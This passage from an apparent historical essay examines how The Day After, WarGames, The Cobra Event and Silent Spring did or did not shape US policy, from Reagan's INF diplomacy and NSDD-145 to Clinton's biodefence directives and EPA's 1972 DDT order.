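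Reagan also kept SDI. He hoped it would eventually make nuclear missiles useless, so the programme may have come from the same fear of nuclear war that the film aroused, but he had announced it seven months before he saw the film. SDI made agreement with Moscow harder. Soviet officials believed it would militarise space, and disputes over how to handle it held up new talks throughout 1984.

### Able Archer and the Soviet war scare

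Able Archer has attracted the most attention of the rival causes. It was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 NATO tried new message formats and simulated moving its forces through several stages of alert. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions and put some of its air units in Eastern Europe on alert. A US intelligence review in 1990 concluded that Soviet commanders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

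Other analysts disagree. In a May 1984 estimate, which the National Security Archive has published, the CIA "strongly" believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Simon Miles titled his 2020 article on the exercise "The War Scare That Wasn't". Torigian's *Article Review 1024* (2021) reviews that article.

However, what Reagan had heard by January 1984 matters more for explaining his speech than how frightened the Soviets were. The State Department's historians report in *135. Editorial Note* that they found only one document, an intelligence bulletin of 10 November, informing him or other senior officials of the Soviet alert. But McFarlane recalled in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction several times during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. Although he was remembering conversations from 26 years earlier, the lack of documents does not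 disprove his account, since officials do not record every conversation.

The historians conclude that it "remains unclear" what prompted Reagan's diary remark about Soviet paranoia. The likely prompt is the next document in their collection, a memo McFarlane sent Reagan on 16 November, two days before the remark. McFarlane wrote that analysts and observers recently back from the Soviet Union had uniformly reported great anxiety there. Reagan could have got the idea from this memo without either Able Archer or *The Day After*.

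The best evidence that the war scare affected Reagan dates from June 1984. He wrote in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to explore this face to face with the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko. He also read a memo from the CIA director about Soviet military behaviour and called the events "really scary", according to the National Security Archive. These reactions may have strengthened his desire for a summit, but they came five months after the speech.

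### Allies, protesters and voters

European governments had to defend the new missiles to voters who feared them, so they had good reason to want Reagan to sound willing to negotiate. Matlock listed nervous West European opinion among the administration's obstacles in 1984, because it gave Moscow less reason to make concessions. Britain also warned Washington about Soviet fears it had learned of from a KGB double agent in London. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink* describes the warning as urgent. But the surviving British summary of Able Archer in Reagan's files dates from March 1984, so allied worries about public opinion explain the January speech better than allied intelligence does.

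The nuclear freeze campaign had troubled the White House well before the film. In April 1982 Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". That June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York's Central Park. Maar found memos in which officials proposed to weaken the movement without attacking it, by sympathising with people's fear of war and presenting Reagan's policies as the way to prevent it. Reagan said publicly that his "heart and soul" were with those who talked about the horrors of nuclear war, but he rejected a freeze.

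The White House later used the same approach in its publicity about *The Day After*, and parts of the January speech resemble that approach. Maar therefore objects to biographers who treat Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons as the whole explanation and ignore the domestic pressure on him. Existing public anxiety may have produced both the film and the speech. The film probably added to that anxiety in November 1983, and so may have given Reagan's advisers another reason to want a reassuring speech. Bush's remark about an uneasy public is consistent with this, but he blamed the unease on the lack of communication with Moscow.

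The 1984 election was also on the advisers' minds. Robert Gates of the CIA told the breakfast group that relations were unlikely to improve for a year, and that the question was how to lay "building blocks for the second term". Reagan complained in his diary when reporters described the speech as electioneering. The minutes suggest the reporters were partly right, although Matlock had wanted an earlier date to avoid that impression.

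### The treaty of 1987

None of these pressures produced an agreement in 1984. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to new arms talks in January 1985, a year after the speech. Chernenko died just before the talks were due to open that March, and Gorbachev succeeded him.

Gorbachev's arrival is the best explanation for the treaty. Reagan had proposed much the same bargain in 1981, and earlier Soviet leaders had refused it. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles be tied to limits on SDI, which removed one of the main obstacles. Reagan still had to accept the result over the objections of conservatives who distrusted Moscow, and his dislike of nuclear weapons probably made this easier. Intondi argues that awareness of the film, the Central Park rally and the freeze campaign partly motivated Reagan to sign. They may have played some part,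 but they cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its position.

Soviet television showed *The Day After* in May 1987, when the negotiations were well advanced and after Gorbachev had made his concession.

### Applying the four tests

The film could not have started Reagan's arms control policy or supplied the terms of the treaty, because both were older. It could have influenced the January speech, which officials wrote in the three months after Reagan saw the film. No earlier draft of the speech is known.

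Reagan's feelings about *The Day After* are unusually well documented, but there is very little documentary evidence that the film affected his decisions. On the day he saw it, he wrote in his private diary that it had left him depressed, and he had little reason to exaggerate there. The conclusions he drew in the same diary supported his existing policy. When the hacking thriller *WarGames* worried him that year, he asked his officials whether its plot was possible. There is no known record of a similar request after *The Day After*.

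Craig's account suggests a small counterfactual in which Reagan never saw the film. He asked to see it over his chief of staff's objections, and ABC's lawyers sent the White House a copy on request. If the chief of staff had got his way, the generals would still have given the briefing that Reagan ordered in 1981, and Shultz would still have wanted to revive the talks that the airliner disaster had interrupted. The Stockholm conference would still have opened on 17 January, ten months before the election. Reagan would very probably have made a similar speech at about the same time. He might have put less feeling into it, but nobody can show that from the documents. A treaty in 1987 would have depended on Gorbachev in either case.

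The INF Treaty had lasting effects. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. It was one of the most effective arms control agreements of the Cold War, whatever part *The Day After* played in it.

The evidence supports only the claim that *The Day After* affected Reagan's state of mind. He already feared nuclear war, and the film depressed him. Years later, he still thought of it when he recalled the war-plan briefing. The film may also have made him more willing to listen to Shultz that November, though he never said so.

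## Presidents who asked whether the plot could happen: WarGames and The Cobra Event

Four months before he saw *The Day After*, Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He then asked his top general whether that could really happen. Bill Clinton did much the same after reading *The Cobra Event* (1997), Richard Preston's novel about an engineered virus. An aide later told a similar story about Joe Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film.

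A president's question can change policy even if the story that prompted it is far-fetched. The officials best placed to answer are often those who have been warning about the danger for years, and answering gives them the president's attention and a reason to propose what they already wanted.

### Warnings before the film

Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, begins its account of the warnings with Willis Ware, the head of RAND's computer science department. In April 1967 Ware gave a conference paper on the risks of letting many people use a computer remotely. A computer in a locked room was fairly safe, but once people could reach it over a line, anyone who broke into one part of a network could roam through the rest. The Pentagon was about to build such a network, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Lawrence Roberts, the ARPANET's chief scientist, begged his superiors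 not to impose a security requirement. He said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers.

Ware also advised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1999), an official history, describes Ware urging the agency to take on computer security in the mid-1960s, though many of its staff did not want the job. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked for a security check of databases that held material at several levels of secrecy, and testers took control of the entire system from a remote terminal. Even so, the Defense Department did not open its Computer Security Center, under NSA management, until 1 January 1981, which was still more than two years before *WarGames*.

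### From Ware's office to Camp David

In 1980 the screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were unsure whether their hero could plausibly get into the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. A hacker had told them about programs that dialled every number in an area code and noted which ones a modem answered, but they assumed a military computer would have no public telephone line. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, and its press office put him in touch with Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. Ware told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

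Lasker also got the film to the president. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Santa Monica freeway and signalled that he would call her. He then arranged a screening at Camp David, where Reagan watched the film on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

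The following Wednesday Reagan met senior officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new missile and arms talks. According to Kaplan, he put down his notes, retold the plot and asked General Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a former NSA employee who was the Pentagon's liaison with the agency. A week later Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think." Memos, working groups and studies followed, and Latham drafted a directive that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he had asked the question.

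### What the directive ordered

The directive, NSDD-145, covered telecommunications as well as computers because the two technologies were merging. Its text, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that foreign nations were already extensively using technology to exploit these systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. Agencies had to secure every system that handled classified information. They also had to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, in proportion to the threat. The government would encourage and advise private companies to protect their sensitive information, and help them where appropriate.

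The defence secretary became responsible for carrying out the policy, and the director of the NSA became its "National Manager". The director could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve all security standards and equipment, and review agencies' security budgets each year. A committee chaired by whoever held Latham's post would write the detailed policies, and NSA staff would serve as its secretariat.

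The directive's text is narrower than Kaplan's claim that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the United States. The standards were binding only on federal agencies, and the National Manager needed a department head's permission to examine that department's facilities. Even so, the NSA, a secretive military agency, would now approve the standards for civilian departments, and senior officials would decide which kinds of private information were sensitive.

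Reagan's question about the plot of *WarGames* led to a policy on the kind of computer break-in the boy commits in the film. The policy's published text doesn't address the film's central danger, a computer that almost launches a nuclear war. The general in command at NORAD had told the screenwriters that he liked their message about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons.

### How much rests on one account

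Most versions of this story go back to Kaplan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) cites his book, as does the consultant David Kalat in *Nervous System*. The Modern War Institute at West Point summarises a talk Kaplan gave there, and MEL Magazine quotes him for the scenes at the White House. These retellings add little evidence, and some exaggerate. In Kaplan's book Reagan asks a question, but in the West Point summary he orders his national security advisers to investigate. Kalat writes that the White House "quickly drafted and published" a directive that took fifteen months and, according to Kaplan, was confidential.

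Mark Weinberg, a White House press aide who watched WarGames with the Reagans, independently confirms part of the story. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. But he remembers Nancy Reagan asking "Could that really happen?" as soon as it ended, and he took her to mean an accidental nuclear disaster. He also denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons.

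The link between Vessey's answer and the directive is harder to confirm. None of the retellings quotes a memo that mentions the film, and Johnson explains the directive without referring to the film. In his account, the main pressures were Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the embassy in Moscow and fear of people breaking into American computers. A group of National Security Council staff led by Kenneth deGraffenreid pushed for the NSA to take charge. Johnson's explanation is also flawed, because he lists the exposure of John Walker's spy ring among the causes, and Walker was arrested eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

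Officials had been fighting over this policy since Jimmy Carter's presidency. Carter's directive had left the roles of the NSA and the Commerce Department unclear. Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, stalled further decisions, hoping that Reagan's administration would favour his agency. The National Security Council was reviewing Carter's directive by October 1983, and if that review began before June, WarGames cannot have prompted it.

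Without *WarGames*, Latham, deGraffenreid and the NSA would still have wanted a stronger policy, and they would probably have got one. Reagan's question may well have led to the policy sooner, since it gave Latham a chance to present his views to the president. The question may also have made computers more prominent in the policy. NSDD-145 expanded the defence secretary's responsibility from communications to computers, but the Pentagon had been moving in that direction since it opened the Computer Security Center.

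### A film clip in Congress

While officials worked on the directive in private, Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, chaired three days of public House subcommittee hearings on computer security in September and October 1983. Members watched a clip from *WarGames*, and their first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of a group of Milwaukee hackers called the 414s. *The Story of the 414s* (Orlando, 2020) recounts how the group got into computers that year at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and at a New York cancer hospital. Another witness later wrote, in a post preserved by Hack Liberty, that reporters had packed the room and he had counted at least sixteen video cameras.

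The film's effect is hard to separate from that of the real break-ins. In the subcommittee's report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), Patrick says that hackers had created an account at Los Alamos called "Joshua", the password in the film. Some of them had evidently seen or heard about *WarGames*, but it may not have given them the idea of breaking in. They got in because the laboratory had never changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual. Patrick told a congressman that he first questioned the ethics of what he was doing when the FBI came to his door.

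The 414s also exposed a gap in the law. Glickman asked the FBI whether deliberately entering someone else's computer without permission was a crime in itself. Floyd Clarke, an assistant director, replied that it was not necessarily a federal crime if the intruder did no damage and obtained no information. *WarGames* illustrated the problem well, because its hero thinks he is only playing a game.

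However, Congress had begun work on a law before the film. *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (House Committee on the Judiciary, 1984) records a hearing on a computer-crime bill on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. Another committee took up a bill to protect small businesses in July 1983 (House Committee on Small Business, *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act*, 1983). That October, the White House counsel raised no objections to Clarke's prepared testimony, which reviewed several recent FBI investigations and gave general support to two bills (Fielding, *Testimony of Floyd Clarke on Computer Crime*, 1983).

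Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984, as part of a large crime bill, and followed them with the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that *WarGames* was "a critical part of the dialogue" and that participants described it as a realistic depiction of the threat. The hearing record supports him on the film's place in the debate, but not New America's stronger suggestion that Reagan's question led to the law. Without the film, members would still have had the earlier bill and Patrick's testimony, though the hearings might have drawn less television coverage.

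The subcommittee also warned that the publicity was misleading because the media concentrated on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. The film had drawn attention to outsiders, but Ware, who had helped make it plausible, testified that insiders had committed the great bulk of known computer crimes in the commercial world.

### How Congress cut back the NSA's role

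Members of Congress attacked NSDD-145 almost as soon as Reagan signed it. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving the NSA any part in Americans' daily lives, because the law limited the agency to spying on foreigners. The Commerce Department wanted control of computer security. Congress settled the dispute with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Brooks promoted. The NSA kept responsibility for national security systems, and the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency within the Commerce Department, took over the rest. The bureau lacked expertise, so the NSA continued to advise it.

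MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns kept the directive's main committee from forming. Johnson contradicts this and describes a committee that the NSA dominated, with its secretariat in the agency's offices. But the part of the directive that most alarmed civil libertarians lasted only three years.

Senior officials' attention did not last either. Intruders broke into government computers during Clinton's presidency, about a dozen years after NSDD-145. Kaplan writes that the threat shocked senior officials and seemed new to them, because they had forgotten the directive or never heard of it. The 1986 Act, however, is still the main federal law against hacking.

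### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

In 1997, at an exclusive gathering called Renaissance Weekend, a molecular biologist urged President Clinton to read *The Cobra Event*. In the novel, a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York that makes its victims mutilate themselves. A vLex review of *Germs*, a book about biological weapons, reports that Clinton pressed the novel on friends and officials, including House Speaker Newt Gingrich. He also had Pentagon officials brief him on whether the plot was plausible, and they did not reassure him.

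Clinton then led a discussion with outside scientists and cabinet members on 10 April 1998. They discussed how advances in technology might affect the control of biological weapons and the response to them, according to the White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998). The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) names the participants in a photograph, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the genome scientist Craig Venter and Jerry Hauer, who ran New York City's emergency management.

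Officials did not present the meeting as a response to a thriller. The announcement cited Clinton's longstanding interest in the issues. The press secretary linked the meeting to that January's State of the Union address, where Clinton had called for inspections to catch countries cheating on the treaty against biological weapons, according to a report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). The press secretary also said that Clinton wanted a full briefing on the dangers of genetic engineering. That topic is the closest match between the novel and what the White House did, because treaty inspections and most preparations for terrorism did not depend on engineered germs.

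Six weeks later Clinton signed two directives. PDD-62 dealt with terrorism, including biological and chemical attacks, and created a national coordinator at the White House. PDD-63 dealt with attacks on infrastructure and computer networks. The administration also sought several hundred million dollars for research and began stockpiling vaccines.

Clinton discussed the novel himself in January 1999, when two *New York Times* reporters asked how he had become interested in the subject. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999), he first mentions terrorist attacks, including those on the World Trade Center, the Tokyo subway and a federal building in Oklahoma City, then the Soviet Union's biological and chemical programmes, and computer hackers. He mentions futuristic novels only after these, remarking that "sometimes people with an imagination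 are not wrong". *The Cobra Event* interested him partly because Preston had described his sources, which Clinton thought fairly credible. He had also read a book about terrorists who shut down telephone networks, but he could not remember the title.

Presidents seldom acknowledge a novel's influence so openly. But Clinton was defending his policy nine months after the roundtable, and people had already mocked him for getting it from a thriller, so he had good reason to put the real attacks first.

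### What else was driving biodefence

The dates support his emphasis on real events. In March 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Two senior Soviet scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, had defected in 1989 and 1992 and described a huge biological weapons programme that violated the treaty. Richard Clarke, then working at the White House, recalled in *Finding the Right Balance against Bioterrorism* (1999) that Clinton had asked for a study of "asymmetrical threats" almost five years earlier, about three years before the novel appeared. Clarke also named Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran as a reason for concern. Lederberg (1999), in *The Threat of Biological Weapons Must Be Addressed*, also pointed to the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein's more recent behaviour.

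A reference book from ABC-CLIO dates Clinton's orders on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction from 1994 to 2000. It describes them as "perhaps" based on his reading of *The Cobra Event* and of *The Coming Plague*, Laurie Garrett's non-fiction book about epidemics. The first orders came before the novel, so the novel cannot have started the policy.

The novel may have made Clinton push harder. The *Germs* review quotes a national security official who called him "obsessed" with biological weapons after the Pentagon briefing. A president's interest can matter when responsibility is scattered, and Clinton admitted in 1999 that twelve parts of the government had been working on these threats without proper coordination. The new coordinator was meant to fix that. Clinton said an incident involving defence computers had also helped show the need for better organisation, so the novel was not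 the only reason for the change.

### The complaint about exotic threats

Within three weeks of the roundtable, the story was well known enough for a cartoon. *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998) shows Clinton finding the novel more frightening than the memo and spending millions on biological defence. Lobbyists notice, and Clinton's aides slip other popular novels onto his reading list. The cartoon raises the serious objection that someone who can get a story to a president may bypass the officials whose job is to compare dangers. A family friend got *WarGames* to Reagan through his wife, and a biologist recommended *The Cobra Event* to Clinton at a social gathering.

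*Science-Fiction Policy*, published in MIT Technology Review in November 1998, called the planned spending "an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". The criticism is fairer when applied to engineered germs than to the programme as a whole. Clinton told the *New York Times* reporters that an attack on an American city in the very near term was too unlikely to worry about much, though he thought terrorists would probably attempt or threaten a chemical or biological attack somewhere within a few years. He described a crop duster spraying a crowd in Washington, which would not require genetic engineering. But he also imagined terrorists hiring a scientist to make anthrax that resisted every known antidote. He hoped genome research would let doctors identify such a variant from a blood sample and quickly adapt the vaccine.

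Clinton said he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if nothing had happened in twenty years and critics could call him a kook. Less than three years later, in autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The bacteria came from a known, unengineered laboratory strain, and common antibiotics worked against it. Faster diagnosis and stockpiled medicines were useful against such an attack, but defences designed for Preston's virus would have added little.

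## Silent Spring and the ten years to the DDT ban

The *New Yorker* began printing excerpts from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in June 1962, three months before the book came out. President Kennedy was alarmed by what he read there and asked his science advisers to look into it, two decades before Reagan asked about *WarGames*. Apart from its opening fable about an imaginary town, the book consists of evidence about real pesticides, which Kennedy's advisers could check. Thrillers rarely offer such evidence. This matters because agencies and courts have to give reasons for their decisions, and they can cite a study of poisoned birds but not a fable.

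Ten years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mentioned Carson's book by name in its order against DDT.

### The invented town

The opening chapter, "A Fable for Tomorrow", is a couple of pages long. A "strange blight" comes over an American country town, and people and animals sicken and die. Distillations' *Loud and Clear* picks out the images that gripped readers: silent birds, dead fish and flowers drooping by the roadside. Some weeks earlier, a white granular powder had fallen on the town. Carson writes that the people "had done it themselves" and that no witchcraft or enemy was to blame. She then admits that the town does not exist, but says each of its misfortunes has happened somewhere.

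The fable doesn't name a pesticide, but its powder sounds more like dieldrin or heptachlor than DDT. Government aircraft sprayed DDT in oil, whereas they dropped the other two, which are more poisonous than DDT, as granules on the southern states to kill fire ants.

According to the historian Michelle Mart's *Rhetoric and Response* (2010), Carson uses the later chapters to explain how the chemicals work, follow them through water, soil, plants, insects, birds and fish, and only then turn to cancer and other harm to people. For example, DDT passes from sprayed alfalfa to the hens that eat it, then into their eggs and the people who eat the eggs. Carson drew on medical journals, Audubon Society bulletins and the Department of Agriculture's own publications. *Consumer Reports* observed in January 1963 that little in the book was new, but that most of the critical material had been scattered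 through pamphlets, surveys and technicians' speeches. Carson objected to putting poisons into the hands of people who knew little about the harm they could do, but she did not call for an end to all insecticides.

Mart considers the fable an effective way to draw readers in, but no survey separates its effect from that of the other chapters. Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*, thinks the book succeeded mainly because of Carson herself, who already had three best-sellers about the sea. Other writers had covered the same chemicals and attracted little notice.

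### How the industry answered the fable

The chemical company Monsanto replied with a fable of its own. "The Desolate Year", which appeared the month after *Silent Spring*, imagines a country without pesticides, where insects, famine and disease take over. Other critics cited Carson's invented town as proof that the whole book was unscientific exaggeration. Carson's fable therefore let opponents attack the book without dealing with its evidence.

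The industry's spokesmen also told frightening stories. Robert White-Stevens of American Cyanamid warned on CBS television in April 1963 that following Carson would return humanity to the Dark Ages, and that insects and vermin would "once again inherit the earth". He also disputed that birds were disappearing, using the Audubon Society's annual Christmas counts to claim that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 per cent in two decades. Stoll reports that scientists quickly refuted the argument once it reached a scientific journal in 1964.

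Velsicol, which made chlordane and heptachlor, threatened to sue Carson's publisher. Stoll puts the pesticide trade association's publicity campaign at $25,000, while American Heritage's *Rachel Carson and Silent Spring* (2026) says the industry spent $250,000. The campaign probably helped the book. Between 10 and 15 million people watched the CBS programme, many of whom had heard of the controversy but not read *Silent Spring*. Carson, who was ill with cancer, came across as calm and White-Stevens as extreme.

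### What had already turned people against spraying

Scientists had warned about DDT since 1945, when Carson offered *Reader's Digest* an article on it and the magazine turned her down. The public took more notice after 1957, when the Department of Agriculture began two huge programmes to eradicate insects. In the South, its aircraft spread dieldrin and heptachlor against the fire ant, and farmers and conservationists protested when fish, birds and other wildlife died. In the Northeast and Midwest, they sprayed DDT against the gypsy moth. Long Island residents led by the ornithologist Robert Cushman Murphy sued to stop the spraying. They lost, but the case added to the bad publicity. The two programmes brought Carson back to the subject.

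Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government announced that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused thyroid cancer in rats. Cranberry sales collapsed. Carson drew on the existing fear of nuclear fallout in food, and the first pollutant she names in Silent Spring is strontium-90 from fallout, not a pesticide. In the summer of 1962, newspapers reported that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects abroad.

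The government had also begun to cut back on DDT before Carson's book appeared, though the book may have speeded this up. According to EPA's history of DDT regulation, the Forest Service banned spraying near water on parts of its land in 1957. The following year the Department of Agriculture began to phase DDT out of its own programmes, and the area it sprayed fell from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967.

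American use of DDT peaked in 1959, at nearly 80 million pounds, three years before *Silent Spring*. By the early 1970s it was just under 12 million pounds a year, a fall of about 85 per cent before the ban took effect. EPA attributed the decline to insect resistance, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. The first two would have reduced sales even without Carson's book. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the Department of Agriculture had another estimate of more than 25 million pounds for 1970. American production rose every year until about 1962, but a growing share was exported.

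### Kennedy's advisers, the Senate and the 1964 law

The table sets out the official steps that followed the book.

| Date | Step | What it did in law |
|---|---|---|
| May 1963 | Report by Kennedy's science advisers | Nothing by itself; it advised agencies and Congress |
| From May 1963 | Senate hearings | Nothing by themselves; they created a public record |
| 1964 | Amendment to the pesticide act | Ended the sale of products that officials had refused to approve |
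| May 1970 | First appeals court ruling on DDT | Let environmental groups challenge the government's failure to act |
| December 1970 | EPA opens | Took over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture |
| January 1971 | Second appeals court ruling | Forced EPA to start cancelling all remaining uses of DDT |
| June 1972 | DDT order | Cancelled nearly all remaining uses from the end of the year |
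| October 1972 | New pesticide act | Gave EPA stronger powers over all pesticides |
| December 1973 | Third appeals court ruling | Upheld the DDT order |

At a press conference on 29 August 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he had told the government to take a closer look at pesticides. He replied that officials were already examining the matter, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". This is good contemporary evidence that the book influenced the inquiry, though Kennedy said the work had already begun.

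Kennedy's advisers reported on 15 May 1963. They treated pesticides as necessary to modern farming, but recommended that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic chemicals should be the goal". They also wanted the health and interior departments to have a say in which products the Department of Agriculture approved. Carson called the report a vindication, and almost every newspaper article about it credited her with prompting it. The columnist Joseph Alsop was less impressed, and compared the report to an old lady's lecture to "a confirmed drunk".

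Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings the next day. When Carson testified on 4 June, he greeted her as "the lady who started all this", echoing a remark that Abraham Lincoln supposedly made to Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Carson asked for strict control of aerial spraying and the eventual elimination of persistent pesticides.

The hearings drew attention to protest registration, an odd feature of the law. Manufacturers had to register a pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. If the department considered a product unsafe or ineffective, the manufacturer could insist on registering it "under protest" and go on selling it. The department could then only report the violation to a federal prosecutor. Ribicoff demanded the names of the products sold this way. The department refused at first, then named seven.

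Congress abolished protest registration in 1964. The department could now cancel a registration itself, and the manufacturer had to prove in the proceedings that the product was safe. This is the legal change that *Silent Spring* most plausibly hastened. It came less than two years after the book and followed hearings whose chairman publicly credited Carson. But she was not the only influence on Congress. In the spring of 1964, for instance, new evidence indicated that pesticides had killed some ten million fish in the Mississippi over four years.

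DDT itself stayed on sale. In April 1964, the day after Carson died, the agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, told the Senate that he was prepared to cancel registrations if the evidence justified it. His department began cancelling uses of DDT only in November 1967, starting with minor ones such as killing houseflies and cockroaches. The historian Thomas Dunlap, whom Mart quotes, concludes that neither the book nor the controversy changed the use or regulation of pesticides "in any significant way". His conclusion fits the mid-1960s but underrates the 1964 amendment, which became important once somebody went to court over it.

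### Scientists and lawyers go to court

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group of scientists and lawyers, began suing over DDT in 1967, along with older organisations such as the National Audubon Society. They could call scientists to testify about particular harms, which mattered more in court than general alarm.

In October 1969 EDF and its allies asked the agriculture secretary to cancel every registration of DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), a notice of cancellation started a long review, in which the manufacturer could ask for a scientific committee and a public hearing while it went on selling. Suspension stopped sales at once, but the secretary could order it only to prevent an "imminent hazard to the public".

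The secretary cancelled some uses, invited comments on the others and did not answer the request for suspension. In May 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that his silence amounted to a refusal, which the groups could challenge. In January 1971 the court ruled that he could not delay notices of cancellation while he studied the matter privately, because the law gave the public a part in the decision. Chief Judge David Bazelon noted that the secretary himself had found a substantial question about DDT's safety, and concluded from the history of the 1964 amendment that Congress had meant any such question to trigger the notices.

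By then the secretary no longer had the power to decide. President Richard Nixon's administration had created EPA, which took over pesticide regulation on 2 December 1970. This moved the decision away from a department whose main job was to help farmers. Carson had called in 1963 for an independent department to settle disputes over pesticides, but EPA's creation had more immediate causes than Silent Spring, published eight years earlier. Stoll points to an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland and the huge first Earth Day in April 1970.

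EPA issued the notices eight days after Bazelon's ruling. According to the hearing examiner's summary in EPA's record of the case, their preamble cited scientists' concern about DDT in the environment, recent official restrictions and the court's decision. The summary does not mention Carson.

*Silent Spring* may still have had an indirect effect. If it helped bring about the 1964 amendment, it also helped create the rule that EDF used to force EPA to act. This argument is more convincing than the popular one that readers rose up and demanded a ban, because each step after 1964 is recorded in a legal document. The book's influence on the amendment is the least certain step, since Congress might have closed such an obvious loophole anyway.

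### The hearing and the order

Thirty-one companies that sold DDT products asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972. The transcript ran to 9,312 pages and included testimony from 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner then recommended keeping every use that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. He apparently accepted that DDT was a hazard to wildlife, but concluded that the disputed uses did not harm wildlife and that DDT did not cause cancer.

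William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, overruled the hearing examiner on 14 June 1972. His reasoning, published in EPA (1972), weighed the risks of DDT against its benefits. DDT lasted for years in soil and water, travelled far from where farmers had sprayed it and built up in the bodies of animals and people. Label instructions could not prevent this. Laboratory birds that ate DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, laid eggs with abnormally thin shells. Eggs from the wild also had thinner shells than older eggs in museums. Researchers made the connection only after Carson's death, so some of the best evidence that DDT harmed birds appeared after her fable about a spring without birdsong.

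The evidence on human health was much weaker. DDT had caused tumours in mice, but nobody had adequate data on cancer in people exposed to it. Ruckelshaus called the possibility of human cancer "remote and unquantifiable" but thought it still justified requiring a clear public benefit. He found no such benefit on most farms. About 86 per cent of DDT went on cotton, yet growers used it on only 38 per cent of their cotton acreage, and other insecticides worked.

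The main substitute, methyl parathion, broke down faster but could kill the workers who applied it. Four people had died when tobacco growers began using it. Ruckelshaus therefore delayed the ban until the end of the year so that officials could train farmworkers. He also allowed DDT on green peppers, onions and stored sweet potatoes if growers could show that they needed it, writing that environmental problems called for "a scalpel, not a hacksaw".

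In the background to the order, Ruckelshaus wrote that Carson's book had stirred public concern about pesticides and that the investigation of DDT was "a natural outgrowth" of that concern. Legal texts rarely credit a book in this way. But he was summarising events from ten years earlier, and he credited *Silent Spring* only with the concern that led to the inquiry. His reasons for the ban came from the witnesses and exhibits.

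The manufacturers asked the courts to overturn the order, and EDF sued because it thought the order did not go far enough. The appeals court rejected both challenges in December 1973. By the following year, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1974), EPA had cancelled the few remaining registrations too. One appointed official banned DDT, under a law that Congress had last substantially changed eight years before the ban. Popular accounts are often unclear about who made the decision. Distillations, for example, writes that the US Senate banned DDT.

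Several states had acted against DDT before Ruckelshaus did. He was following their example, according to timpanogos.blog's *Early history of EPA* (2015), which adds that the decision suited the activist image he wanted for his new agency and did it little political harm. Four expert committees had also told the federal government between 1963 and 1969 to phase out DDT.

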